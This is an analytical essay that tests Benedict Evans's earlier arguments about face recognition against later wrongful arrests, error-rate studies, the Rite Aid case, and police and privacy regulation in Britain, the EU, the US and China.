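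This supports Evans's view that the people around the system do much of the damage. But the warning he wanted has not worked well as a remedy. The police in Jacksonville Beach had such a warning in a written policy from 2022, which stated that results were only investigative leads. According to the ACLU, the policy did not explain what evidence officers needed before asking for a warrant. In Reno, Killinger's lawyers blame the city for failing to train its officers, Futurism reports, so a court may have to decide whether officers there were warned at all.

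Awareness alone would also not stop the software's mistakes from carrying over into photo line-ups. Face recognition looks for the people in a database who most resemble the suspect. When police put one of these candidates in a line-up, they add "fillers", innocent people chosen because they look like the candidate. The candidate usually looks more like the real culprit than the fillers do, so an honest witness is likely to choose the candidate. The officer then wrongly believes that the witness's choice is independent evidence. The ACLU found this pattern in more than half of the 15 cases.

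A careful officer who knew that the software could be wrong might still consider a line-up the proper way to check. After settling a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit barred its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. This rule seems more useful than telling officers to be sceptical, because it deals with a mistake that scepticism may not catch.

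We cannot tell from fifteen cases how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest. Police run many searches, so the known errors may be a tiny share of them. But a wrongly arrested person may never learn that police used the software. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police did not tell the court they had used it.

The racial pattern is also hard to interpret. The ACLU (2024) said that, as of January 2024, every publicly known case involved a Black person. By 2026 the list included white people, though Yu and Wessler say most of those arrested were Black. A model that makes more mistakes on Black faces would produce this pattern, but so would police who search for Black suspects more often or check those matches less carefully.

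### Rite Aid

The case closest to Evans's prediction is that of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020 the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the commission barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

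According to the commission's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, loaded poor-quality pictures into it and failed to train staff properly. One supplier expressly declined in its contract to guarantee that the product was accurate. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single person, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so Rite Aid could have discovered the fault without understanding the model.

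Rite Aid disputed the allegations, most of which concern careless use, but accepted the settlement. The commission also alleged that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, but the company's poor photographs and lack of testing make it difficult to tell how much of that difference came from the model.

### Error rates in the software

Controlled tests can separate the tool's faults from its users', because they involve no shop assistant or police officer. Three months after Evans's second essay, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a comparison of 189 algorithms, using about 18 million photographs. Digital Trends reported that the software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times more often than white people. The difference varied by algorithm. In verification, the rate of false matches was often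 10 to 100 times higher, while some of the most accurate identification algorithms showed no detectable difference.

These differences in error rates are faults in particular products. They support Evans's claim that machine learning is not inherently biased, since some developers largely avoided the problem. But it would be odd to blame users for these faults, because an officer can learn that the computer makes mistakes without knowing that it makes far more of them on some faces than on others.

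The British results are more striking because police were using the software. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm that police used for retrospective searches of a national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.

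In the same episode, the police accepted a fault in a model even though they knew about it and knew whom it affected. The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had raised the match threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

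In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that a replacement algorithm would be available to forces from 2027. It describes the software as "highly accurate and without bias" after independent testing but gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether "without bias" means equal rates or a difference too small for the test to detect. If the new software removes the disparity while the same officers make the same searches, most of the fault must have been in the old software.

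The two kinds of failure also make each other worse. Suppose police check every match equally badly, without prejudice. If the software produces 100 times as many false matches for one group, innocent people in that group will face about 100 times as many unjustified investigations per search. Better checking would protect everyone, but it would not make the burden equal. Evans's division between a technical problem and a "human" one works for a satnav that directs a driver into a river, because the driver can look out of the window, but it works less well when the checker is comparing two similar faces. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30 per cent for professional examiners in simulated face recognition tasks.

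Evans's prediction about the vendor was also too narrow. It left out large official systems, which can spread a mistake further than a small contractor can. Rite Aid resembles the unsophisticated buyer he had in mind, but the UK software served a national police database. In Dillon's case, a sheriff's office ran a statewide system that 196 agencies could use by 2022.

### Whether models are harder to audit than organisations

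Critics often call a neural network a black box because nobody can read its reasons from its many internal connections. Evans replies that organisations are no more transparent. A company may have a formal process for making decisions, but people do not follow it exactly and often cannot explain their own judgements. His example is NASA, which investigated the loss of one space shuttle at length and then lost another for very similar reasons. Various people had information suggesting danger, but NASA did not act on it. Evans calls the belief that institutions follow clear, auditable rules the "Gosplan fallacy", after the Soviet planning agency.

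This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human decisions come with reliable explanations. Bias is also easier to measure in a model than in people. The National Physical Laboratory could run the same algorithm on thousands of faces and count its mistakes, but nobody can give police officers thousands of identical cases and expect them to behave as they normally would.

A single decision can be easier to explain when a person made it than when software did. Dillon's lawyers could list facts that they say the officer knew and left out of the warrant application, but they could not explain why the software had scored Dillon's face so highly. Sometimes the obstacle is legal as well as technical. The ACLU describes the case of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 after a low-confidence result. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but did not get enough information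 before trial to challenge the system.

Evans expected tools for looking inside models to improve, and they have. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified millions of "features" in one of its language models. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to an idea a person can name, and strengthening one changed the model's answers in a predictable way. In 2025 the company's researchers traced some of the steps a later model took to reach its answers, although they found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

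So far, this progress has done little for people like Dillon. People found the known faults in police software by testing its results, which was already possible in 2019. Often nobody was required to run those tests, or nobody was willing to act on them.

### Whether machine learning was on a path to understanding

Evans's other forecast, from 2019, has aged badly. He wrote that the term "artificial intelligence" creates a largely false impression that we are on a path to something that "actually understands". "We aren't," he wrote, adding that dogs were much more intelligent than any machine learning system.

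This was a useful warning about the systems he was describing. His skin-cancer model had no concept of a ruler. But general-purpose models can now identify the ruler in such a photograph and explain why it has nothing to do with the disease. Philosophers can still dispute whether this counts as understanding, but Evans made his point by citing the lack of this ability.

His own comparisons have changed too. In *AI eats the world*, a set of slides from May, Evans (2026) writes that "AI gives you infinite interns". Unlike a washing machine, an intern can follow an instruction and needs supervision. He still describes AI as adding "probabilistic systems" to ordinary software, as he did in 2019. He also says that Amazon, Google and Meta do not know what the products they recommend are, or why people buy them. But he then asks what would happen if recommendations moved from correlation to "an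 understanding" of what those products represent.

Evans poses this as a question and does not say that the change has happened. But he now treats as a business opportunity something he flatly ruled out seven years earlier. He ends the slides by advising readers to "presume radical uncertainty", which would have been a better position in 2019 too. The earlier description still fits the software in the police cases, which compares faces with no information about the people they belong to.

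## When face recognition should be restricted

Accurate software and careful officers would have prevented most of these wrongful arrests, but Evans also feared that a system would work exactly as intended and somebody would use it for a purpose people dislike. The usual example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese government uses face recognition and other surveillance to repress Uyghur Muslims. People mostly agree about extremes like this. For more ordinary uses, Evans turned to the 600-page share prospectus of Megvii, a Chinese supplier whose customers in 2019 included 106 Chinese cities. Its listed uses include identifying lost elderly people, catching tenants who illegally sublet subsidised flats, and dispatching lifts in office buildings.

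### Evans's questions

Evans lists questions people already ask about face recognition systems. They ask whether the state or a private company runs the system, and whether they use it knowingly or it scans them as they walk past. They want to know whether the operator discloses passive scanning and whether they can refuse to take part in active use. They also ask whether the system links a face to a real name or only to an anonymous number, and whether it benefits them or only someone else. The remaining questions, which apply to any database, are where the operator keeps the data, who can see it, and whether people can demand to see or delete their own.

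Three of his examples show how the questions work: the passport gate, the patrol car that checks every nearby face for wanted people, and a property developer who tracks everyone on a shopping street, records what they pick up and links it to their credit cards. The table gives the answers his descriptions imply.

| Question | Passport gate | Shopping street | Patrol car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | The state | A private company | The state |
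| Do people take part actively? | Yes | No | No |
| Do they know, and can they refuse? | They know but have little choice | They may not know | Depends on the police |
| Does it link a face to a name? | Yes | Yes, through the credit card | Yes, for anyone it matches |
| Who benefits? | The traveller and the state | The developer | The public, if it catches criminals |
| What happens to the data? | The state keeps a record | The developer decides | Depends on the police |

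Evans expects most people to accept the passport gate and dislike the shopping street. Adding up the answers would not give that result, because the gate also links a face to a name, creates a record and leaves the traveller little choice. It matters more whether people think the organisation has a good reason to have the information. Evans points out that customers let a phone company know where they are and a bank know how much money they have, but would not let the phone company know their salary.

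The shopping street would be harder to judge if the developer counted visitors anonymously, or followed people by their clothes and gait instead of their faces. Shops already track customers through their credit cards, and Evans asks why tracking them by their faces is different.

The patrol car is a harder case still, even though Evans specifies that the police are looking for real criminals and not protesters. People accept wanted posters, and police already use cameras that read number plates. He also asks why searching old footage for one face sounds more acceptable than scanning everyone who enters the New York subway. He offers no rule for these middle cases and denies that any "analytic process" can produce one. He thinks the answers depend on culture and politics, so they will differ between countries. For example, he says most people in Britain see national identity cards as a breach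 of civil liberties, while people in France accept them without worry.

Evans gives up on analysis too early. Analysis can identify the facts on which people's disagreement about privacy depends, even though it can't settle how much they should value privacy. If the patrol car stores faces that match nobody, police can later use the scans to find out who visited a clinic. Deleting those faces immediately would prevent this, and people who disagree about whether to trust the police might still agree on a rule that requires it.

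### Ethics boards

Technology companies first responded to these worries with ethics boards and codes of conduct, which Evans calls necessary but insufficient. A company can promise not to build an inaccurate system, but nobody plans to make mistakes, and a promise not to build a harmful one requires agreement about what is harmful. Megvii's ethics board approved the company's business of selling surveillance systems to cities. A company that refused such work could not stop others from doing it, because by then any software company could build products that used face recognition.

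Events in 2020 and 2021 support him. In response to protests over police violence, IBM left the business, Amazon stopped selling to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law, according to Selinger and Hartzog's *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Clearview AI, a less cautious company that had copied three billion photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, carried on. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Miami's police assigned two detectives to run the FBI's pictures of rioters through Clearview's app, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

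### The right level of abstraction

Evans therefore wants binding law, which can require audits, punish carelessness and prohibit particular uses. The difficulty is deciding how general the law should be. When the financier Bernie Madoff's fraud collapsed, the right place to intervene was financial services, and nobody proposed regulating Excel or blamed his landlord for failing to notice. Even within financial services, governments have separate rules for mortgages, credit cards and the stock market, so Evans doubts that one law could cover police cameras, phone unlocking and filters that turn a face into a kitten.

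Evans developed the argument in *Regulating technology* in July 2020. A government can tell Ford to reduce emissions, he wrote, but it cannot tell Ford to fix parking. Rules also conflict. The head of one competition agency told him that the agency had ordered a technology company to do something that the privacy regulator then forbade. Evans accepts that technology needs regulation, but warns that the cost of compliance falls most heavily on small companies.

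By early 2024 Evans was applying the same reasoning to AI in general. *The problem of AI ethics* uses the British Post Office as its main example. The Post Office prosecuted shopkeepers for theft because faulty accounting software showed that money was missing, and courts convicted nearly a thousand people over 15 years. Nobody called for a "SQL Regulator" (SQL is a standard database language), because the failure lay with the institutions that refused to admit the faults. Evans argues that parole decisions, mortgages and drug discovery also need different expertise, and that no single field of ethics could cover them all. He compares writing laws for AI at that stage to writing laws for aeroplanes in 1910.

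The Post Office case supports Evans's argument less than he suggests. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, which made it harder for the shopkeepers to defend themselves. That rule applied to computers in general, and a better general rule might have helped. His comparison with cars also allows for regulation at more than one level, since governments set safety standards for vehicles as well as rules for drivers. A law could similarly require independent tests of all face recognition software sold to police and still regulate each use separately.

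San Francisco's 2019 ordinance made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" any face recognition technology (Davis Wright Tremaine, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, 2019). Officials then discovered that the ordinance also banned the city's own iPhones, even with face unlocking switched off (Techdirt, *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*, 2019, quoting the original report in Wired). In December the city let employees keep the phones if they unlocked them with passcodes (Engadget, *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones*, 2019).

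Evans had predicted almost exactly this mistake three months earlier. But an exemption corrected it, and the ban on police use survived. The ordinance was also narrower than a ban on the technology, because private companies could still use it, as MIT Technology Review pointed out.

### When a change in scale is a change in principle

In April 2024, *AI and problems of scale* made an argument that fits awkwardly with Evans's preference for separate rules. It begins with Georges Simenon's detective, Inspector Maigret, who has a telephone exchange hold a call so that he can listen in. People accept police listening to one call with a warrant, but not to every call all the time. Evans then returns to the patrol car and concludes that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle".

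American law already limits how far officials can automate some tasks that they may do by hand. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, although they need none to follow the car themselves. The federal firearms agency may not keep gun records in a searchable database, so its staff must look through them by hand.

If scale matters this much, judging each use separately may miss the main danger. Suppose a supermarket, a transport authority and a police force each run a camera system that seems acceptable. Together, the three systems could record most of a person's day, but a rule about supermarkets would not cover the combined record. Evans does not address this problem.

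Evans was also wrong about an existing kind of surveillance. He wrote that police had widely deployed number-plate cameras and "no-one has really noticed". In fact, San Francisco's ban grew out of a 2009 case in which a plate reader misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen. Six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits that followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). Opposition has since grown. In October 2026, Tempe became the first city in Arizona to ban plate readers (De Young, 2026, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*). San Diego's council voted against its own cameras a month later (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). Evans had allowed that attitudes may "settle and resettle", but people do not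 always become more tolerant of surveillance as it becomes familiar.

### The case for a ban

Hartzog and Selinger base their case on this cumulative danger. They use "obscurity" to mean the protection people have when strangers cannot easily find out who they are. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, they argue that face recognition destroys obscurity, that seemingly harmless uses teach people to accept the loss, and that US law makes mass surveillance nearly inevitable. They see a similar problem in the EU's AI Act.

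In their 2020 paper, Selinger and Hartzog distinguish faces from fingerprints because police can photograph faces from a distance, many at a time, without anyone's cooperation. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint records. They add that perfect accuracy might make the technology more dangerous, because officials would want to use it more often. Fear of ending up on a watchlist could also keep people away from a protest or a place of worship. They quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested: "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database."

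In *What Happens When Employers Can Read Your Facial Expressions?* (2019), Selinger and Hartzog argued that a ban on face recognition should include private companies and start before society becomes dependent on the technology. But they also said that narrower bans, covering police body cameras or schools for example, would be "an important start". They could therefore support many of the same laws as Evans, though only as a step towards a complete ban.

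Stark disagrees with Evans even about face filters, which Evans mentions as obviously different from police cameras. Stark argues that animated masks accustom people to having software scan their faces and help companies improve it. He compares face recognition to plutonium, which governments control strictly because it is so dangerous and has so few legitimate uses. He says using face recognition to confirm someone's identity online would be like heating houses with plutonium, since other methods work as well.

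That argument is good for phones, where a passcode is enough, but weaker for an unknown attacker caught on camera, where police may have nothing except the face. The comparison to plutonium also understates how hard a ban would be to enforce, because plutonium is scarce and difficult to make, while anyone can copy software.

By August 2020, 13 cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned their agencies from using face recognition. According to San Francisco's ordinance, the technology's danger to civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" (VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the ordinance partly because real-time tracking would remain a threat even if engineers corrected the technology's errors. Portland, Oregon, restricted companies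 as well as city agencies, and was the only US city to have done so by April 2021, according to Common Dreams (2021).

Some bans did not last. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that Virginia decided to drop its ban on local police using face recognition after a year, as crime rose and the technology's developers lobbied harder. California let its ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire in January 2023.

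### The police case and the reply

The British government defends police use mainly by pointing to arrests. Fixed cameras that scanned passers-by in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, roughly one a day. The Home Office says some of the suspects were wanted for rape or kidnap. It also cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area from the previous year, and a 21 per cent fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls.

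The arrests are a real benefit, and a ban would lose them unless police could find the same people in other ways. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office does not compare the area with a similar one that had no cameras. It also does not say how many people the cameras scanned, and without that number no one can judge whether the intrusion was proportionate.

At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were stopped but not arrested for a breach, and if the software identified all 86 people correctly, none of those stops was a technical error. Evans had in mind this kind of disagreement, between people who think this is a sensible way to supervise sex offenders and people who object to stopping those who have kept to their conditions.

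Civil liberties groups reply that live face recognition searches everyone to find a few people. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that they call it "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government published rules for using it in immigration enforcement, with safeguards for watchlists and minimum accuracy levels. The campaign group Big Brother Watch criticised this expansion. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could cause the system to flag the wrong people (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026).

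This expansion is some evidence for Hartzog and Selinger's prediction. Ministers defend the technology by pointing to rapists and kidnappers, but the government also wants to use it for administrative immigration cases.

### The law in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act comes close to answering Evans's question about the patrol car. Police may use live identification in public places only when strictly necessary to search for certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find a suspect in a serious crime. The crime must be on a list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives mobile police cameras looking for wanted people in a shopping mall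 as an example of what the law forbids.

The prohibition covers only the use of these systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains that companies may still develop and sell them. A search generally falls outside the prohibition if it happens after the person is likely to have left the place, though stricter rules for "high-risk" systems then apply.

The Act therefore treats live scanning differently from searches of old footage, a distinction Evans could not explain. The reasons given in its recital 32 are that live scanning can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and that it leaves officers little time to check a result before acting on it. The point about time is convincing, but the one about feeling watched applies to old footage too, since police who search it for one face must compare that face with every face recorded, and they can use the same footage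 to identify protesters.

The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live biometric surveillance but compromised on a ban with exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Each member state now decides whether to allow those exceptions. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy has begun using real-time face recognition.

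The UK government announced a more permissive plan on 4 November 2026. It would require independent tests for bias, introduce one legal code for police and another for businesses, and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. The plan also covers "similar technologies" and other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The government is also paying to triple the number of live face recognition vans.

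Police could use live scanning only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". That is true almost everywhere in a large city, so the condition will do little to limit scanning unless the law also requires a reason to expect a particular person or specifies how serious the offence must be.

William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven questions that the plan leaves open. He asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether each application is acceptable, and which safeguards Parliament will put in the law itself and which it will leave to a code. He also asks what meaningful oversight will involve, how national standards will emerge, who will enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the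 watchdog will have enough money. Webster expects police to add face recognition to body-worn cameras and drones, which would bring the patrol car Evans described much closer to reality.

### The law in the United States and China

The United States had no federal law on face recognition as of August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). Cities have tended to ban government use, while states have restricted particular uses. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) found that 15 states limited police use in some way by the end of 2024. Six allowed it only for serious crimes, and five required police or prosecutors to tell defendants about its use.

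Montana and Utah were the first states to require a warrant. Laperruque argues that this stops the police from identifying everyone at a protest but hardly hinders their investigations, because a picture of someone committing a crime already gives them grounds for a warrant. But both laws have gaps. Montana lets police seek a warrant to identify witnesses, so an assault at a demonstration might become an excuse to identify the whole crowd. Utah exempts places such as airports and state schools.

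China's Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect on 1 June 2025. They require organisations to assess the risks before using face recognition, and to offer people who refuse it another way to prove their identity. An organisation that stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The measures forbid face recognition cameras in hotel rooms, toilets and changing rooms. Cameras in public places must serve public security and have clear signs, a rule that restricts property developers far more than it does the police.

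The table applies each set of rules to the patrol car.

| Rules | What they restrict | Could police scan everyone for people with outstanding warrants? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Nearly all face recognition by city agencies | No |
| Montana, 2023 | Police identification without a warrant | No |
| EU AI Act | Live identification by police in public places | Only for the listed purposes, normally with prior approval |
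| UK plan, 2026 | Use of biometrics by police and other public bodies | Yes, if they believe wanted people could be present |
| China, 2025 | Collection and use of face data | Probably, on grounds of public security |

San Francisco's law comes closest to regulating the technology, though it covers only one kind of user. The other laws mostly regulate uses, as Evans recommended, but that approach does not settle how strict a law should be, and they differ widely.

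### Whether the European or the Chinese model has spread

Evans ended his 2019 essay by asking whether other countries would adopt the EU's approach to privacy and technology or China's. Megvii was already selling its city systems in 15 countries outside China. That shows demand for the equipment, but a city can buy Chinese cameras without copying Chinese law or politics.

The European model for regulating companies has spread further. Evans noted in 2020 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to any business with users in Europe, wherever its servers are, and that California's privacy law had a similar effect within the United States. China's measures include risk assessments and limits on what companies may collect, and are closer to European data protection than to the surveillance of Xinjiang.

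Governments have not settled on either model for police use of face recognition. Britain plans to permit much of what the EU prohibits, Italy is using live identification within the EU, and the American states that require warrants are extending their own legal tradition. The choice Evans described was too simple, because a government can restrict face recognition in shops and still let the police use it.
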